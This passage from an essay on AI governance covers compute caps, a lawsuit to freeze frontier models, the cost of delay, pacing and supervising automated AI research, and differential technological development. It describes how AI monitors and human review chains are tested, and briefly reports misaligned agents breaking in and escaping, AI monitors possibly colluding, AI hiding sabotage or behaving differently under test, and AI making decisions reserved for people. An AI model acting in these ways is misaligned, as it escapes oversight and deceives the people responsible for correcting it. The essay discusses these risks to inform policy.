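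Both plans depend on rival states agreeing to limits and being able to check on each other. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages. Some advocates of slower but continuing development see such an agreement as a possible next step. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their plan would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They would use that year to put a more durable policy in place, and MIRI's agreement is one of the options.

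### Better algorithms and the compute caps

A limit on compute restrains AI only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that cast doubt on whether it does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed they took more. The proposed limits compare with 10²⁶ operations as follows.

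| Limit on training | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 10 times higher |
| Aguirre's exemption for small models | at most 10²⁶ | the same or lower |
| Aguirre's reporting threshold | 10²⁵ | 10 times lower |
| Scher and colleagues' ban | 10²⁴ | 100 times lower |
| Scher and colleagues' approval threshold | 10²² | 10,000 times lower |

Aguirre's cap would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models, and some might have been small enough to escape strict liability. His counting method could raise their totals, because it would add the training compute of any larger model whose output Anthropic used. Even so, the cap is not a tight restraint, because it is well above what some of the most capable models in the world required. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose would have ruled out any model that needed more than a hundredth of Anthropic's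 figure.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that even with the latest improvements, matching them would still take about that much. If so, a ban at 10²⁴ would prevent such models for now, and a cap at 10²⁷ would not.

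Both limits would become less strict as AI training became more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and would then be legal under their agreement. Aguirre's agency would have to lower its cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ within four years to keep it equally strict. If AI systems doing research raised the yearly improvement to tenfold, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take only two years. A single discovery can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

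Aguirre anticipated that algorithms might make a lower cap necessary or make compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate systems by their abilities and risks. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June 2026, the company has recommended using a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs and also considering what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. This threshold would determine which models are regulated but would not ban any.

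Governments cannot keep lowering a cap indefinitely, because it would eventually apply to ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think governments might be unable to monitor these computers and should not do so in any case. They would therefore ban research into better algorithms so that the cap can stay where it is.

Limiting research compute would also slow that search, and less intrusively, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, cutting research compute to a tenth, with labour unchanged, would reduce the speed of progress to about 35% of what it was. The effect could be greater if AI did the research, since AI labour also needs compute. The exponents are only one analyst's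 assumption, but they show why a cap on individual training runs is not enough. Aguirre's cap would not restrict most experiments, whereas Scher and colleagues propose monitoring nearly all large groups of chips.

The objection is serious for any fixed cap but much weaker against a cap combined with limits on research. Those limits make the prohibition more intrusive, and governments would have to adopt it early. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their agreement would work technically if states implemented it at once, but warned that further progress could make it less effective. Algorithms that companies have discovered since then will still be available when the agreement begins.

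### A lawsuit to stop development

A court order could stop development without any compute threshold. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The four nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could destroy humanity, and they warn that the companies' plans could lead to a permanent loss of control.

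The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and of interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. They say they were harmed because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence among the unlawful practices. No court had ruled when the article appeared the next day.

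Aguirre wanted new legislation to clarify that judges could issue orders of this kind. The plaintiffs are seeking one under a general business law that was not written with superintelligence in mind, so they have more to prove. If they win, the order will bind only the companies they sued, and other companies, American or foreign, could continue. The suit may have more effect by forcing the defendants to explain in court why they are building something their own leaders have called a threat to civilization.

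### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence would cure most diseases, prohibiting it would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Nick Bostrom, who warned of the treacherous turn in 2014, developed this objection in his 2026 work on the timing of superintelligence. He considers the interests of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance, it can be rational for them to accept a considerable risk of catastrophe. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

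A simple calculation with illustrative numbers, not Bostrom's, shows how strongly the case for delay depends on the size of the risk. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone or end nearly all death from disease and ageing, and that only the survival of people now alive matters. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% today, waiting can save at most 10% of people now alive, on average. About a tenth of them would die within 13 years, so a longer delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. With a 50% risk, the limit is about 86 years.

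This counts against the argument that a 10% risk of extinction justifies a halt of several decades. Under these assumptions, a halt that long makes sense only to someone more pessimistic, as MIRI itself is. But the assumptions leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a delay. They also treat every outcome in which people survive as a success, so a world in which everyone was healthy but nobody had any say over technology would count as a complete success.

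Aguirre answers that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he admits that cures will take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But the world already has millions of scientists, and he would give them better tools instead of replacing them. One such tool, DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the structure of proteins and took about 100,000 times less compute than the language model GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

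If this is right, waiting does much less harm. In the calculation above, tools that halved the death rate would extend the longest worthwhile delay from 13 years to about 26. But the reply fits Aguirre's plan better than MIRI's. His caps leave room for very capable research tools, while MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ operations and its limits on research into general AI would leave scientists with existing general models and new narrow ones. Aguirre also writes that if superintelligence offers some further benefit, almost everyone will still be able to enjoy it after a delay. That is true of a short delay and a young population, but someone who is 80 may die before the delay ends.

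Bostrom prefers a later pause, but to stop just before superintelligence, developers would have to recognize that they were nearly there. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. By the time of a late pause, companies might also have AGI that could automate the remaining research. An early halt would lose more of the benefits, but governments would not have to impose it when continuing was most tempting.

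The comparison with surgery also assumes a patient who can weigh the risks and refuse. Some people would accept a 10% chance of death for a much longer life and others would not, but they cannot choose separately, because one superintelligence would put everyone at risk. The Statement's demand for public support is meant to address this problem. It would allow humanity to take Bostrom's gamble if the public had agreed to it and scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence was safe.

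## The case for pacing and supervising automated AI research

Some people who share these worries would let development continue but supervise the use of AI to build AI. They want governments to be able to see how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, limit how fast those systems improve, and interrupt the work if it becomes dangerous. MIRI, by contrast, wants to halt development before AI can do the research itself. Advocates of pacing think this automation is already under way, and that people can slow it enough to stay in charge of it.

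Chan and colleagues made a detailed case for pacing and supervising automated AI research in September 2026. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain. But an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their powers in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

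### Seeing inside the companies

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so AI could take over much of a company's research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either do not properly cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must measure. The researchers' first priority is therefore to make it visible through standard reports to governments and outside auditors.

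Some of the figures would help predict an intelligence explosion. For example, a company would report how it divides research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need this split to estimate whether progress would speed up under full automation. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, would show that an explosion had begun. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems more internal work, how they oversee those systems, and what has gone wrong.

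Because companies might leave things out of their reports, Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before internal use, or work inside the companies permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants, and federal examiners supervise large banks in a similar way. The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are best at AI research.

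In November 2026 the safety laboratory Apollo Research proposed a more specific reporting standard. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, distinguish between doing research, reviewing it and deciding what research to do. Companies usually publish figures on the first, such as the share of code that AI writes. That share is already above 90% at Anthropic, so it can hardly rise further and says little about who is in charge. The proposed standard concentrates on review and decisions. Companies would report:

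- the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a piece of code, that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers
- the time from an AI agent's action to a monitor's warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a remedy
- how independently AI works on each kind of research task, on a scale from 0 to 5, and how much compute AI agents can spend on experiments without asking
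- which decisions only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and every case in which an AI made one anyway
- how often the people responsible for those decisions reject proposals that contain planted flaws.

US airport security already uses a similar test to planted flaws, adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens to see how many its staff notice. The time measurements can also show where a delay arises. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

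Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to convene a task force to write the standard quickly. They doubt that voluntary disclosure will be enough. They report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and partway through, the assessors lost permission to verify how much compute went to safety.

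### Constraining the research and preparing for its effects

The second priority for Chan and colleagues is to steer and constrain the research. Before a company could expand its automated research, a government might require good monitoring, consultation with people outside the company, or a limit on how much more capable its systems could become in a given period. The paper does not propose a number for that limit.

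Governments, AI companies and data centre operators would also prepare ways to pause specific workloads. An operator could then suspend one company's automated experiments while a hospital's software kept running in the same building. This would disrupt far less than shutting down the whole data centre, so officials could act on weaker evidence. To prevent escapes like the Hugging Face break-in, some tests would have to run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet.

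Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers. A badly designed mechanism might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one, so a law meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could contribute to capture. They also count delayed benefits as a drawback. To get more of the benefits sooner, governments could use prizes, tax incentives and compute grants to support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases.

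The third priority is adaptation, in case an explosion happens anyway. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI systems. They would fund medical countermeasures early, because a virus spreads by itself but someone has to make and administer a vaccine. They would also use AI to speed up their own work, which would help them keep pace with the technology but could lead them to delegate more decisions to it. Chan and colleagues therefore want safeguards on governments' use of AI and want citizens to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

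### What the companies have proposed and done

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for progressively stronger measures during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass safety tests. He proposed that independent testers examine any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei thought AI might eventually need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials, but he did not want to adopt them before the evidence supported them.

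By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. Progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

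Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the dangers of advanced AI on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways, so he now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

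His plan began with giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

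In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block dangerous training and internal use, as well as public releases. Covering training and internal use is an important addition to his June proposal, because automated research happens inside the company before any release.

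The outline would also require a company that developed a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Complying with the law would not protect companies from lawsuits, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

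Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has paused some model launches. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would postpone the training run further if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on new capabilities.

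OpenAI has been both promoting recursive self-improvement and warning about it. In September 2026 it said its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, while Pachocki said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Apollo's report quotes a warning from OpenAI that careless self-improvement could end in "humans losing practical control over AI development". A week after OpenAI's announcement, Altman said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

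In November, Pachocki made the more concrete proposal that companies agree on shared limits to their models' capabilities and not exceed them until researchers had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. He warned that AI could begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027, but gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI首席科学家提议限制AI模型开发，警告AI最快2027年自我加速*, 2026). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

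### How much time these steps buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run with better methods.

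The two assessments measure different things, since a company can lose customers in six weeks even if the field as a whole hardly slows down. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, and the forecast does not measure whether it succeeded, but the delay gives society little extra time.

The waiting periods do more, because they restrict which models can do research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
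|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They assume that companies apply the wait throughout the acceleration. The longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

A fixed wait between models lengthens each cycle of self-improvement by a larger proportion as the cycles get faster. If a model takes 90 days to help produce its successor, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer. If better AI cut the 90 days to 14, the same wait would double the length of the cycle. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four cycles a year, however capable the models became.

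The rule's exact wording would matter. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait, and each generation might bring a larger improvement than the last.

Even the longer wait provides less than half of the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. Another principle in his outline, pacing the frontier, could add time by blocking models whose capabilities outpace their safety. The AI Futures Project considers limits on compute for AI research, like those in Larsen and Dean's plan, more promising.

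The deeper disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks AI can be safe, its benefits are great, and authoritarian states must not build it first. A stronger version of his plan could work if alignment takes a year or two, but if it takes ten, the plan would mostly provide time to negotiate something stricter.

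### Whether voluntary steps survive competition

When AI company employees published their letter on pacing in July, some critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Pachocki answers that a company that slows down alone may hand control of the technology to one that does not (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic has similarly argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

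Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The mechanism probably works better for testing than for pacing, because copying a delay is more likely to make a rival fall behind than copying a safety test.

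Competition also makes human supervision harder to sustain. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for people. Without that waiting, the sessions could finish up to five times as fast. As AI speeds up the other steps, each remaining human check takes up a larger share of the total time, and a company has more to gain from removing it.

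Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Chan and colleagues, like Amodei, want a law, which could provide this by imposing the same delay on every company it covers. President Trump has opposed broad limits on AI development. But Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, so the government may accept supervision more readily than limits on the pace of development. Voluntary steps may still help by showing lawmakers what is practical, and Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

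### Who decides when to stop

Anthropic itself decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough to train the next model, and it will also decide when they are. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to leaving such decisions to the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

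Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. They would work beside Anthropic employees who might earn five times as much, and many would eventually apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this by making evaluators compulsory, but it would still need to specify who pays them and whether they may later join the companies they inspect.

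A numerical limit would leave less room for discretion. Pachocki proposes to base one partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the words, or parts of words, that actually come next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct continuation. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower scores mean better predictions, so companies would agree not to go below a set limit. They would have to test their models on the same text, because some texts are easier to predict than others.

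Pachocki argues that perplexity is harder to manipulate than ordinary benchmarks. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replies that companies could manipulate it too and that it does not track the full range of a model's abilities. He adds that a limit could push companies to concentrate on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and still make the model more capable. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures, which would be harder to evade but would require someone to decide how much each one counts.

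A government agency could make that judgment, and it would have no product to sell. But Chan and colleagues warn that vague criteria would make it easier to favour one company. Amodei's June proposal would limit the government's blocking power to the four risks and include protections against political favouritism. In November he added that decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process. Lifland thinks disputes over judgment are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is immature, but he would still rather give the power to government than leave it with companies that profit from continuing. A court appeal could protect a company from an unfair decision, but a long appeal would be risky if the company could keep training during it.

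### When reviewers rely on AI

Human reviewers cannot check most of the work that automated AI researchers do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people would need almost two years to read them all at that rate. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but perhaps not fast enough.

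Supervision is still possible. Factory inspectors do not examine every product, and a small sample can be enough if it is selected reliably. But AI systems do most of the selecting here, and AI monitors may share the blind spots of the systems they watch or even collude with them. A government report that every AI agent had a monitor would therefore be little evidence that people could catch a dangerous one.

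Apollo's proposal to measure the whole chain addresses this problem. Suppose monitors flag 99% of planted flaws, the filters pass half of those on to people, and people recognize 80% of those they see. Human reviewers then catch only about 40% of the flaws, although the monitors alone look almost perfect. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

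A bad result would be strong evidence that supervision was failing, but a good result would be harder to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The test also covers only flaws that people think to plant. If AI systems became much better than people at hiding sabotage, reviewers could catch every planted flaw and still miss the real ones.

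Pacing could keep automated researchers within the range that people can still test. With a 60- to 90-day wait, for example, evaluators could study a new model before it influenced its successors. They could also check its work with an older model that they understood better. This would help only if the older model was trustworthy and still capable enough to follow what the new one was doing. The older model is less likely to keep up when the improvement between generations is large, which is a reason to limit the size of each step as well as to require a wait between them.

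## The case that AI could widen human choice over technology

Some researchers think humanity has little say over the direction of technology today, and that advanced AI could give it more. They assume the AI would be aligned and many people could use it. Slowing AI research would give people more time to decide about technology, but they could still decide badly.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024), in *The Choice Transition*, observe that people are good at steering on a small or medium scale, as when they plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but much worse on the largest scale. The people of the 1870s presumably did not hope that their great-great-grandchildren would live with nuclear weapons and climate change. People understand little about the long-run effects of their actions, care more about the near future, and struggle to coordinate even when they agree. As a result, many separate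 choices can produce something nobody chose. For example, people wanted to eat meat, and markets responded with factory farming, which many find repugnant.

### How AI could help people decide

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to improve human judgement. AI advisers could work out a policy's likely effects and answer as many questions about them as people had. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. An equally persuasive AI could presumably also talk people into false beliefs.

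Forecasts are easier to trust because anyone can score them afterwards. If an AI had a long record of accurate forecasts, officials would have some reason to heed its warnings about a new technology. They would have less reason if a warning concerned events decades away, because the forecasts in its record would have looked much less far ahead.

AI could also help rivals negotiate. Suppose two AI companies would both slow down if they knew their best models were about equally capable, but neither will show its model to the other. They could agree to have an AI system examine both models, report only whether they were close enough for a deal, and then erase everything else it had learned. Each company would have to inspect the system first, in case the other had tampered with it.

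MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but it is very hard to verify that nobody is developing them. An AI inspector could search a laboratory thoroughly without passing on its trade secrets, so the laboratory might agree to let it in.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people will need this help because AI that can replace human researchers would, more likely than not, produce a century of technological progress in ten years.

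Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A March 2025 estimate found that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because AI was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year and companies' hardware for running it was growing about 2.5-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI does only a little of the world's research, but it would matter a great deal once AI did as much as people. In the estimate's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after that point, which still multiplies it by about ten million over a decade.

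Progress grows more slowly than research effort because researchers make the easier discoveries first, and adding more researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold because experiments take time and equipment is scarce. Even the conservative scenario exceeds that requirement by a factor of 1,000, without assuming that AI sets off an explosion by improving its own software.

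The allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess, and the conclusion would be weaker if they slowed research much more than assumed. The calculation also uses average progress, so a decade of very large advances in mathematics and computer science could count as a century of progress even if medicine did not advance. Human control depends more on whether progress accelerates in weapons and other technologies that people might want to refuse.

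To show what such a decade would be like, the two imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

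### What can wait until AI can help

One response is to concentrate on alignment and leave everything else to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, expanding the search by hand today has limited value. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and technologies for changing people's preferences until later.

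Other problems could arrive before AI can solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a government or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not help restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

Some solutions are available only for a limited time. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will share its benefits, but once one of them has built it, that country will no longer have a selfish reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, until then, both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The expected share is the same, but the first 20% would make far more difference to a country than the last.

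Scientists have a similar deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to act soon, because they would lose most of their influence once AI could do their jobs.

Institutions also need time to prepare. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could change their rules and train staff before they urgently needed AI advice. They could also agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion had begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that they would not delay acting because the change was gradual.

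### The choice transition

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope for something more ambitious, a choice transition. They describe history as a series of forces, from physics to biological evolution to human culture, each of which produced the next without foresight. After a choice transition, somebody would deliberately steer which major new forces emerged. The transition would be a process, like the Industrial Revolution, and not a single moment.

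Competition between companies, one of today's unchosen forces, can push a technology into use even when everyone involved dislikes the result. After a choice transition, companies and governments might foresee this and agree on how to avoid it. That would require a sufficiently powerful group to understand where events were heading, care about the distant future, and be able to coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the world falls far short on all three, but that AI could help with foresight and coordination.

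Many factions with different aims could bring about the transition without a single ruler if they could reliably recognize shared problems and cooperate to prevent them. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters might be enough. But an immortal dictator or a single AI could also be in charge, since the concept describes an increase in control without specifying who has it. If a dictator gained that control, almost everyone else would lose what control they had.

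The two writers expect a choice transition to happen eventually and probably to be permanent, because whoever could steer could also keep rivals from emerging. A commenter on the essay replied that permanence would require controlling all competition forever, even among ideas within the steering institution, since people learn by trying things and keeping what works. This is a good reason to doubt that the transition would be permanent, but people could control technological progress without a permanent transition.

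### Choosing which technology comes first

People could also gain some control by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But governments could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, they could fund vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

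The idea is much older than the name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as an early example. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended Bostrom's principle to ideas. They wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capabilities.

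Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a defensive version in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin favours technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Bostrom gave states a larger role and counted surveillance among the technologies worth promoting.

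#### A worked example

AI could reverse the order in which a threat and its protection arrive. Suppose, as an invented example, that at the current pace of research, small groups will be able to design a pandemic virus 20 years from now. Engineers will take ten years to develop cheap lamps that use far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Installing the lamps in most public buildings will take another six years, so the protection will be in place four years before the threat arrives. If AI makes all research ten times faster but installation still takes six years, the threat will arrive in two years and the protection will be in place in seven.

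| | Research at the current pace | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps developed | year 10 | year 1 |
| Lamps installed | year 16 | year 7 |
| Threat arrives | year 20 | year 2 |
| Result | protected 4 years early | 5 years without protection |

AI has sped up both technologies equally, but the protection now arrives too late. If the chance of an attack were 5% in each unprotected year, the chance of at least one attack in five such years would be about 23%.

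More generally, let *T* be the number of years until the threat arrives at the current pace of research, *P* the number until engineers develop the protection, and *R* the number they need to install it. If research becomes *s* times faster, then

years without protection = *R* + (*P* − *T*) / *s*

A negative result means that the protection arrives first. As research gets faster, the result approaches *R*, the installation time. In the example, this eliminates the protection's head start. But if engineers had been due to develop the lamps ten years after the threat arrived, a tenfold acceleration would have cut the unprotected period from 16 years to 7.

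Bostrom was considering a case of this second kind when he argued in 2002 for developing superintelligence early. He thought it would shorten the time between the invention of dangerous self-copying nanomachines and the deployment of defences. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts this. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. In *Which Future?* (2026), he adds that defence often depends on society-wide responses, which happen only as fast as institutions can act. For example, fire is easy to start, but by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on protection against it.

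The formula suggests that help with installation might be the most valuable. Governments could start fitting lamps before the threat was close, or use AI to plan the work and robots to do it. They could also delay the threat, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

#### Telling protection from threat

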